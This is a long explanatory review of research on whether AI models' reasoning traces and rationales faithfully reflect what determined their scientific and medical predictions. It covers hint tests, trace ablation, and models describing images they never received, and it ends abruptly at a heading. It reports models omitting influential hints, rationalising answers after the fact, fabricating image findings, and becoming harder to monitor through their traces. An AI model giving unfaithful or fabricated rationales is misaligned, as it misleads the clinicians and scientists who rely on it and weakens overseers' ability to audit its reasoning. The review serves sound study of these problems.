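# Do AI models' stated reasons match the evidence behind their scientific predictions?

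## What it means for a rationale to track the evidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in writing. Scientists have started using them to predict which disease fits a patient's symptoms, whether a molecule is toxic, or what a protein does. The models also give reasons for their predictions. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. A *rationale* is any reason a model states for its answer, whether before or after giving it.

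People read rationales to decide whether to trust a prediction and to work out why a bad one went wrong. Both uses assume that the rationale is true and that it influenced the answer. This assumption is common in research. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain of thought accurately describes the model's computation. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did so, but that figure is rough because the sample is small and a language model did much of the sorting.

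### One prediction, three questions

Suppose a chemist gives a model the structure of a molecule and asks whether the molecule is toxic. The model says yes, giving as its reason that the molecule contains a nitro group (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms attached), which chemists associate with toxicity in some compounds.

Suppose a model predicts that a molecule is toxic and gives its nitro group as the reason. *Groundedness* is whether the claims in a rationale are true of the input or supported by what the field knows, such as whether the molecule contains a nitro group. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the rationale names what determined the answer, which here depends on whether the nitro group influenced the prediction. *Evidence use* is whether the answer changes when the relevant part of the input changes. A chemist could test this by swapping the nitro group for something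 harmless and seeing whether the model still answers "toxic".

It is easy to assume that these three go together, but each can hold without the other two.

Suppose the molecule does contain a nitro group, but questions worded like this one nearly always had the answer "toxic" in the training data, so the model can answer from the wording alone. The rationale is grounded but irrelevant, since the model would have answered "toxic" for any molecule with the same wording. Researchers call such a cue a *shortcut*. It lets the model reach the right answer without making the inference that the task's designers wanted to test.

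Now suppose the model's answer depends on some chlorine atoms at the other end of the molecule, and changes when the chemist removes them. The rationale still cites a nitro group, which the molecule doesn't have. The model uses the evidence, but its stated reason is a *fabrication*, a claim that neither the input nor any relevant answer supports.

Finally, suppose the model writes "contains a nitro group" about every molecule and then bases its answer on that sentence. If the chemist deletes the sentence, the answer changes. So the rationale is the model's actual basis for its answer, even though it is false and the answer has nothing to do with the molecule.

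### Convincing rationales and faithful ones

A fourth property, *plausibility*, is often mistaken for faithfulness. It is how convincing a rationale looks to a reader, regardless of what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers were confusing the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on it for a decision with legal consequences, which could be worse than having no explanation.

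Two of their guidelines matter a lot for science. The first is to keep human judgement of an explanation's quality out of a faithfulness test. People can't see how the model reached its answer, so they end up grading plausibility. Comparing a rationale with an expert's reference answer doesn't test faithfulness either, because the reference describes how the model ought to reason, which may differ from how it did. A toxicologist who approves of the nitro-group rationale has checked the chemistry, which is worth doing but tests groundedness rather than faithfulness.

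They also warned that explanations can help people without being faithful. A system could highlight words in its input as the "reasons" for its answer, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary across tasks and kinds of input, because they didn't think perfect faithfulness was achievable. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes and has to leave something out, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

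### Right answers with wrong reasons

Most scientific benchmarks score only the answer. Scoring the rationale as well gives four possible outcomes. In the table below, a rationale is sound if its claims are grounded and support the answer given.

| | Sound rationale | Unsound rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | The molecule is toxic and contains the nitro group. | The molecule is toxic for another reason and contains no nitro group. |
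| **Incorrect answer** | The nitro group is there and usually signals toxicity, but this molecule is harmless. | The molecule is harmless and contains no nitro group. |

An accuracy score merges the two cells in each row, so it doesn't show how many correct answers came with unsound reasons. Comparing the rows is just as important, because if unsound rationales are as common among correct answers as among incorrect ones, reading the rationale doesn't help a scientist decide whether to believe the prediction.

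Faithfulness research often can't make this comparison. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) keeps only the questions that the model answered correctly, and describes this as standard practice. The purpose is to separate bad reasoning from failure at the task. But it leaves the bottom row of the table empty, and a scientist needs that row most. Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for methods that explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones.

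The cleanest numbers for the top row come from arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use, and so can check a trace line by line. They trained a small model (124 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2) only on valid traces for problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

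| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

In slightly over half of the 750 invalid traces at the bottom of the table, the error was a step that used the wrong quantity. A reader who checked only the form and the sums would have missed it. In one of the study's example problems, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each marsh has 21 manatees, so a trace that adds the manatees where it should add the glands still arrives at the right total.

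Some of the 750 answers may also be lucky guesses. The problems use arithmetic that wraps around at 23, and always answering zero would score about 15%.

The team then trained other models on traces with some sentences scrambled. A model trained with the words scrambled in the first 10% of each trace's sentences never wrote a valid trace, but it scored 60.1% on the longest problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. Scrambling 30% of the sentences hurt accuracy much more, but that model still scored 74.9% on problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model that wrote no trace. So a trace can help a model compute an answer even if it isn't a correct derivation of that answer.

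Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness and don't claim to, and an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful computation internally. Their models are also small and trained on artificial problems, so the 31.6% is not an estimate for a current frontier model. Across the rows, validity on familiar problems was a poor guide to validity on harder ones, and I'd argue from the study's design that this pattern does carry over.

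### Planting a hint

Faithfulness needs a different kind of test because nobody can look up what determined an answer, so researchers usually introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint very likely caused the switch. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning trace mentions the hint.

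The well-known results of this kind come from older models. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would follow a pattern in the prompt, such as the correct option always being B, and then write a justification that left the pattern out. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave explicit hints to two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models still did significantly better at this than ordinary ones.

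The 2026 measurements are higher than earlier ones, and so much more spread out that it no longer makes sense to quote one figure for "reasoning models". Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 reasoning models on 498 questions, 198 of them graduate-level science questions. The share of hint-driven answers that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. On science questions alone, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

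The figures also depend on how the rationales are classified. Researchers usually use a *language-model judge*, a second model that grades the rationale. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The choice of which text to search for the hint matters even more. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the mentions.

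Mentioning a hint is also a weak test. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, counted a trace only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the cue. The cues were a user's preferences, such as political ones, and the researchers placed the same text either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

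Scientific evidence often arrives this way, as raw output from a database or an instrument. But measurements differ from preferences, so whether the same gap holds for, say, a mass spectrum needs to be tested.

A trace that mentions the hint scores well here, but its other steps may not have affected the answer.

### Editing the trace, and reversing the question

Another approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Ablation* means removing one piece of the input or the trace and running the model again. The *flip rate* is the share of answers that change after an intervention. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut some traces short and asked the model to answer from what remained, and inserted a mistake into others. If the answer stays the same after either change, the model probably didn't need that part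 of the trace. They found that reliance on the trace varied considerably between tasks and was only weakly related to how much the trace improved accuracy.

*LIFT* (2025) puts the cutting test into a formula. For a question q, a trace with steps r₁ to rₙ and an answer a, the importance of everything from step i onward is

log p(a | q, r₁ … rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁).

A researcher can measure how much an answer depends on step i and all later steps of a rationale by removing them and recording the drop in the answer's log-probability. A drop near zero suggests that the earlier steps had already determined the answer. Removing steps has an advantage over inserting mistakes, because an inserted mistake may make the text so odd that the model behaves unpredictably for that reason alone.

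Redundancy is a problem for both versions. A model may be able to reach an answer either by recalling it or by calculating it. If a researcher deletes the calculation, the model can still recall the answer, so the answer doesn't change. Barez and colleagues count such a step as causally irrelevant. I think they are right that the step wasn't needed, but the model may still have used it on the original run.

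Jia and colleagues try to clarify what faithfulness means by splitting it into three conditions. P stands for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer.

- Sufficiency: the trace is enough to determine the answer, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
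- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

None of these properties implies another. A hint that sways the answer without appearing in the trace violates completeness, while cutting the trace tests necessity. The two tests can even rank models in opposite orders. When Jia and colleagues blocked the model's access to its trace, the answer shifted less for Qwen3-8B, the model that mentioned hints far more often. They conclude that this measure of necessity is unreliable on its own, but the result could equally mean that the two tests measure different things.

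Hints and edited traces are both artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested whether the problem also occurs in normal use. They used 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

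One pair of questions compared a river in India with a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" when asked if the river was further south, and gave the hemispheres as its reason. It wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs when asked if the salt flat was further south. In the response the paper reproduces, the model no longer mentioned the hemispheres and argued that the two places were too far apart to compare.

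Rates ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These models are old by now, but the method is still useful because it needs only the visible text. However, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the wording of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and this would look much like rationalisation. They found some signs of the lean inside a model before it began its trace, which favours rationalisation as the explanation but doesn't settle the question. Consistent answers are necessary for faithfulness but wouldn't prove it.

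### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from this literature that a chain of thought, without further checks, is not an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this conclusion relies too heavily on tests that use hints. A model's computation runs through many parts at once, so a trace that puts it into a sequence of sentences has to leave something out. A trace that omits the hint may be incomplete and still describe part of what happened.

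The researchers repeated the hint test on small models and found that it marked at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots. In many settings over 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so some of the traces marked as unfaithful had influenced the answers.

Next they sampled each answer many times. If a model leaves the hint out of a trace only for brevity, some other sample should mention it. With the "Stanford professor" hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 tries rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in the question's formatting, extra samples barely raised that chance for the small models.

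Their last experiment is the most interesting. They took a trace that the model had written under the influence of a hint but that didn't mention it, and gave it back to the model with the hint removed from the question. Let x be the plain question, c the trace written without the hint, c_h the trace written with it, and p_h the probability of the hinted answer. The indirect effect of the hint is then the average of

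p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c).

This was above zero for the professor hint in all three small models on all three datasets. The silent traces therefore carried some of the hint's influence and were not just added after the fact.

The judge that looked for hint mentions performed poorly, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. But the findings held when Zaman and Srivastava reran the replacement test, and another test that makes the model unlearn individual steps, on traces without any of the hint's words.

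The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace need not report every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. They still disagree about how bad it is for a trace to leave out a factor that decided the answer. I side with Barez and colleagues when the reader is a scientist. If a model calls a molecule toxic because of a shortcut and its trace mentions only a nitro group, the trace misleads the chemist, even if some of the shortcut's influence passed through the sentence about the nitro group. But Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention a hint doesn't show that the rest of the trace is useless, and a study that reports only whether traces mention hints can't support that claim.

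### What is different about science

Part of checking a rationale is easier in science than in ethics, where there is often nothing to compare the rationale with. A scientific rationale usually describes an object that someone can examine. For example, a short program can test whether a chemical structure contains a nitro group, and a radiologist can look at a scan for a shadow mentioned in a model's rationale.

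Evidence use is harder to test because scientific evidence tends to be redundant. A patient with pneumonia may have a fever, a cough and a cloudy patch on the X-ray. If the model cites the fever and a researcher deletes it from the case notes, the diagnosis will probably stay the same, as it should, because the other findings still support it. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show by itself that the model ignored the fever. To get around this, a researcher can build an *evidence conflict*, an input assembled from two cases so that its parts support different answers, and see which part the model's answer matches.

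Most people can tell when an argument about rivers and salt flats has gone wrong, but far fewer can tell whether a claimed binding site or crystal symmetry is real. A fluent rationale with the right vocabulary will look plausible to everyone else. Experts are expensive, so many studies use a language model as the judge, and it may miss the same errors as the model it grades.

### Which models outsiders can test

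Nearly all of the 2026 measurements above come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The studies by Young, by Gema and colleagues, and by Jia and colleagues all needed the full trace, and some of their methods also need the model's internals. Arcuschin and colleagues could include closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because their test compares only visible responses.

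For the strongest closed models, outsiders depend on what the developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) audited the documents those three companies had made public by mid-October 2026, looking for five items, including scores on a set of faithfulness tests and outside access to raw traces. Each item appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company covered all five. Most of the published figures come from private evaluations, which outsiders can't reproduce without the traces.

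OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both reported that a newer model is harder to monitor, meaning that an overseer is less able to spot misbehaviour by reading its trace. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, and said the model can do far more tasks without any trace. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that its traces remain legible and informative. Monitorability is different from faithfulness, which concerns whether a model gives its real reasons for, say, calling a molecule toxic. But if a model can reach an answer without writing anything down, its trace is weaker evidence of how it got there. A chemist using one of these models can still check the structure for the nitro group, or change the molecule and ask again, without access to the trace.

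## Medical images: correct diagnoses with wrong descriptions of the picture

A model that diagnoses a disease from a picture usually describes the picture first. This part of the rationale is easy to check, because a physician can look at the same picture. For *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024), Jin, Chen and colleagues had nine physicians check the descriptions written by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V is long out of date, so its error rates are no guide to current models, but the grading method still works.

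The questions came from the Image Challenge, an online quiz that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) runs for medical professionals. Each question shows one or more images, such as a CT scan or a photograph of a rash, and offers five possible answers. Jin and colleagues used the 207 most recent questions, from January 2020 to February 2024.

### Grading a rationale in three parts

Researchers prompted GPT-4V to write its rationale in three labelled parts: a description of the image, a recall of medical knowledge that the question didn't mention, and step-by-step reasoning to an answer. Each physician graded questions from their own specialty with the journal's official explanation at hand, marking each part correct, partially correct or incorrect. A correct image description had to identify every key visual element. A description that missed minor details was partially correct, and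 one that misread the image or reported things that weren't there was incorrect.

GPT-4V chose the right answer on 169 questions (81.6%), about as well as the physicians did without reference materials (77.8%). The difference was not statistically significant. The physicians scored 95.2% when they could look things up, and a senior medical student scored 61.4%.

The rationales were worse than the answers. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

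| Part of the rationale | Flawed, among the 169 correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image description | 27.2% (46) |
| Knowledge recall | 8.9% (15) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% (21) |
| At least one part | 35.5% (60) |

More than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flawed rationale, and the flaw was most often in the image description. GPT-4V was much more accurate about what a disease generally looks like than about what the patient's image showed.

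The 35.5% figure is rough because a flaw could be anything from a small omission to an invented finding, and only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. On a subset with two graders, agreement about image descriptions was moderate. The figure may also be too low, because weaker physicians may have missed some errors. In specialties where the physician did better on the quiz, the physician also found more flaws (rank correlation 0.917). But there were only nine specialties, with one physician in each, so differences between the questions could also explain the pattern. Nobody graded the physicians' own rationales, so it isn't known how often a human expert reaches the right answer from a faulty description.

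### The right disease from a misread photograph

One question showed a patient with malignant syphilis, a rare and severe form of the disease that causes skin ulcers. GPT-4V chose the right answer and cited several pieces of evidence for it. But its description of the image was wrong on a point that matters to a dermatologist, because it failed to recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease process.

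The physician's reading shows that the image doesn't support this part of the rationale, but not how the mistake affected the answer. There are three possibilities, and all would produce the same text and the same grade. GPT-4V may have relied on the evidence it described correctly, in which case the mistake was harmless. It may have picked syphilis from the wording of the question and the list of options, then described the image to fit that answer. Or it may have relied on the faulty description and reached the right answer by luck.

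To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the image or correcting the description, and then ask the model again. Jin and colleagues did neither, so their 35.5% figure measures groundedness, not faithfulness.

### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

Jin and colleagues don't report separate error rates for the 38 wrong answers, but their totals allow an estimate for knowledge recall. They found recall errors in 11.6% to 13.0% of the 207 rationales, or 24 to 27 of them. Fifteen of those belong to correct answers, which leaves 9 to 12 among the 38 wrong answers, or 24% to 32%. That is around three times the rate among correct answers, provided both figures count errors in the same way. Image descriptions had errors most often, but the article gives their overall rate only as "more than 25%", which is too vague for the same calculation.

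In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4V in October 2023 on 227 questions with images: 51 from sample papers for the US medical licensing exam, 26 from a radiology exam and 150 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. Accuracy was 84% to 89% on the three licensing papers, 73% on the radiology questions and 63% on AMBOSS (95 right, 55 wrong).

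For the AMBOSS questions, a doctor, a nurse and a medical student compared GPT-4V's explanation with one written by experts. They didn't know which was which or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly.

| | GPT-4V correct (95) | GPT-4V wrong (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the expert's explanation | 19 | 47 |
| No preference | 61 | 8 |
| Preferred GPT-4V's explanation | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4V's explanation interpreted the image | 84% | 93% |
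| GPT-4V's explanation was comprehensive | 79% | 7% |

The test partly measures whether the answer is correct, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people can catch errors by reading rationales. A doctor who knows the right diagnosis will prefer the explanation that reaches it, and an explanation can hardly cover all the evidence for a diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. The row on image interpretation is more informative. GPT-4V interpreted the image slightly more often when its answer was wrong, so the presence of a confident description didn't indicate a correct answer.

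The graders also looked for specific errors, but only in the 55 wrong answers. They found a misunderstood image in 76% of them, faulty reasoning in 45% and made-up information in 18%. The 76% is not directly comparable with the 27% that Jin and colleagues found among correct answers, because the questions, graders and definitions all differed, and Yang's graders knew that the answers they were checking were wrong.

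A smaller study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* (Sussan, Brawley and colleagues, 2026), gave GPT-4V 29 brain and nervous system cases in July 2024 and had it estimate how much the images and the text had each contributed to its diagnosis. Its estimates for the images averaged 63% for the 22 correct diagnoses and 77% for the 7 wrong ones. Sussan and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance on images could be a warning sign. But the percentages are themselves a kind of stated reason, and nobody checked them by removing the image or the text.

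### How much the text gives away

A question about a medical image often comes with a few lines about the patient. These may be enough for a diagnosis without the image, as when a fever and cough suggest pneumonia without an X-ray. The list of answer options narrows the possible diagnoses further.

Yang and colleagues also gave the text of their questions to the ordinary GPT-4, which couldn't accept images. It answered 63% to 67% of the licensing questions correctly, compared with 84% to 89% for GPT-4V, but only 27% of the radiology exam questions. A right answer from GPT-4V on the radiology exam is therefore much better evidence that it used the picture than a right answer on the licensing questions. Sussan and colleagues cite a similar result from Huppertz and colleagues, who found that GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 8.3% with images alone to 29.1% with clinical context added.

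The problem arises when a model gets its answer from the patient's history but cites the image as the reason. Physicians wouldn't object to using the history itself, since they use it too.

### Newer models with the picture removed

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from 2025 use the image at all, by sending them 200 questions that refer to a picture, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no picture attached. A model should point out that the image is missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

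Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes an image it was never given. Asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and mentioned its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle with branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side of a brain scan it had not received. In *CheXthought* (2026), a study of chest X-ray interpretation, every model reported findings every time researchers asked for a reading without supplying an X-ray.

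GPT-5 judged the mirage test, counting a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The tests ran through the developer interface, but consumer chat products reported the missing image more often, except when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six standard benchmarks, three of them medical. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without images. The table shows results for two of the medical benchmarks, calculated from the counts and accuracies in the paper. MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM contains expert-level clinical questions.

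| | Without images | With images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

The mirage score somewhat overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. Random guessing would score about 20% on these five-option questions and 50% on the third medical benchmark, which uses yes/no questions. Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro, which clearly benefited a lot from the images, contradict this on both benchmarks in the table, possibly because they come from a separate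 run.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own patterns. But its explanations were also comparable to the reference ones, and in some cases indistinguishable from them, even though it could not take images as input. An expert grading those explanations could have marked many of them as sound.

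In the other experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. In most categories, it was less accurate than when they left the image out without telling it. Asadi and colleagues think a model that proceeds as if it had an image picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. But the guessing prompt also asked the model to write out its reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who use open guessing to weed out questions that don't need the image will miss some.

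### The NEJM questions again

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 743 questions from the quiz that Jin and colleagues had used, a larger set than in the earlier study. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. So for most of these questions, a correct answer is no evidence that the model used the picture, and misdescribing the picture need not have led to a wrong answer.

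They then picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, nearly twice the 20% expected from guessing. When they replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image dropped to exactly 20%. The original wrong options had helped the model pick the right answer, perhaps because its training data included the same questions from the web. GPT-4o usually refused to answer without the image, as a doctor would want, so it scored only 3.4%.

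Gu and colleagues also read some of the newer models' rationales. As with GPT-4V, they found correct answers based on features that weren't in the image. This is good evidence that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4V, but they didn't publish a rate to compare with the 35.5%.

### Changing the picture or its description

Removing an image shows whether the model's answer depended on it. Yang and colleagues tried this on a single case, in which GPT-4V had diagnosed a pulmonary infarction (lung tissue that has died because a clot cut off its blood) and cited a wedge-shaped shadow on the X-ray called Hampton hump. Without the X-ray, GPT-4V diagnosed bacterial pneumonia instead. Yang and colleagues took this as proof that the explanation was genuine. The change shows that the original diagnosis depended on the X-ray, but a feature other than the shadow could have been responsible.

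Gu and colleagues ran a harder test, using conflicting evidence. For 40 NEJM questions, they left the text unchanged but replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign of brittleness, though some of the new images may have been harder. But GPT-5 still chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, which is far above chance and which a model that ignored images couldn't have done.

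Researchers can also give the model a description of the image. AMBOSS supplies an expert-written hint for each question, typically a short description of the image. When Yang and colleagues added these hints, GPT-4V corrected 22 of its 55 wrong answers by their count, although their accuracy figures imply at least 34. The hints are meant to steer students towards the answer, so they may contain more than a neutral description would. Still, the result suggests that poor image reading caused many of the errors. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) also supports this. Models were often less accurate on medical image questions when asked to reason step by step than when answering directly, and supplying expert-level descriptions of the images reduced the loss.

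These experiments concern wrong answers or average accuracy. For a right answer with a wrong description, like the syphilis case, the equivalent test is to edit the description and see whether the diagnosis changes. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) adapts this kind of test to medical image models and finds that a model may follow whatever reasoning is in its prompt. The edited text could therefore change the diagnosis even if the original description had no effect on the model's first answer.

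Another option is to look inside the model. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open-source models while they answered questions with the image present. These classifiers identified mirage-like answers better than a classifier that used only the wording. The results fit two failures: the model either behaves as if it had visual content that the image doesn't support, or answers from patterns in the text without engaging with the image. A physician reading the rationale would have trouble telling these apart, but cleaning up the text of the questions would probably help only with the second.

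## Grading rationales against what experts wrote

Physicians can check a rationale by reading it, as they did with GPT-4V's descriptions of medical images, but this is slow. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), experts needed about 62 hours on average to grade rationales for 500 medical questions. A language-model judge took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents.

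The fast judge's grades matched the experts' only when it had something to compare the rationale with, so Zhou and colleagues had physicians write out the reasoning steps that lead to each answer.

### From expert steps to a score

MedThink-Bench covers ten areas of medicine, from pathology to ethics. Its questions came from ten public collections, including questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Experts kept those that need several steps of reasoning and left out those with images. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

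The grading then works like this:

1. A model answers the question and writes a rationale.
2. The judge (GPT-4o-mini) receives the question, the whole rationale and one of the expert steps. It answers yes or no to whether the rationale supports that step.
3. The judge repeats this for every expert step.
4. The score is the share of steps that received a yes.

For a question q with expert steps S and a rationale r, the score is

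R = (number of steps s in S for which judge(s, r, q) = yes) / (number of steps in S).

Suppose a model must decide what to do first for a man with an irregular heartbeat and a cold, painful leg. The expert steps might be these: the leg has lost its blood supply, a clot from the heart is the likely cause, and the first treatment is heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing. A rationale that includes the first two steps but recommends immediate surgery scores 2/3, even though its answer is wrong.

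The judge compares each expert step with the whole rationale, so a model doesn't lose marks for using a different order or wording. But the formula measures only coverage of the expert steps, so a rationale that includes them all can score 1 even if it also invents a blood test result. A long rationale also has more chances to cover a step than a short one.

### How well the judge matched the experts

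Zhou and colleagues graded rationales from twelve models in several ways and compared the results with experts' scores. In the table, the correlation shows how closely each method's scores for individual rationales followed the experts' scores. The ranking column (Kendall's tau) shows how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the experts' ranking. For both, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

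| Method | Average scores of the 12 models | Correlation with experts | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.453 to 0.759 | – | – |
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.482 to 0.769 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without the expert steps | 0.823 to 0.907 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Measures of text similarity | varies by measure | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Without the expert steps, the judge had to estimate how many steps a question needed and how many the rationale contained. It gave every model a high score, and its ranking was almost unrelated to the experts' ranking.

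The judge with the expert steps still made mistakes. Experts rejected about 15% of the steps it accepted, and it missed about 16% of the steps that they accepted. In one case it gave credit for an idea that appeared in the rationale but was later rejected there.

It is also unclear how independent the experts' scores were. Zhou and colleagues write in one passage that the experts decided for themselves how many steps each question needed, and in another that the experts checked for the steps already in the dataset. If the experts used the same list as the judge, some of the agreement came from sharing that list. Such agreement would show that the judge can apply a checklist, which is useful, but not that the checklist captures good medical reasoning.

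### The best rationales didn't come with the best answers

MedGemma-27B, a fairly small medical model from Google, had the highest rationale score from the experts, at 0.759, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%, but scored below MedGemma on rationales.

Zhou and colleagues explain the gap in two ways. Some wrong answers came with partly valid reasoning, like the rationale that recommends surgery for the painful leg, and some right answers came from flawed reasoning. The scoring may also have contributed. OpenAI hides o3's full reasoning trace, so o3 may have used steps that the judge never saw. A program extracted each answer by matching fixed text patterns, so it could have marked a correct but oddly formatted answer as wrong.

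Leaked questions don't seem to explain MedGemma's high rationale score. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the questions were in MedGemma's training data. On a subset of 200 questions without signs of leakage, its accuracy fell noticeably, but its rationale score barely changed.

Across the twelve models, the correlation between the experts' rationale score and a correct answer averaged 0.44. Rationales for right answers tended to cover more of the expert steps, but many good rationales came with wrong answers and vice versa.

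None of this measures faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned about any comparison with an expert's reference answer.

### Right classification, different account of the paper

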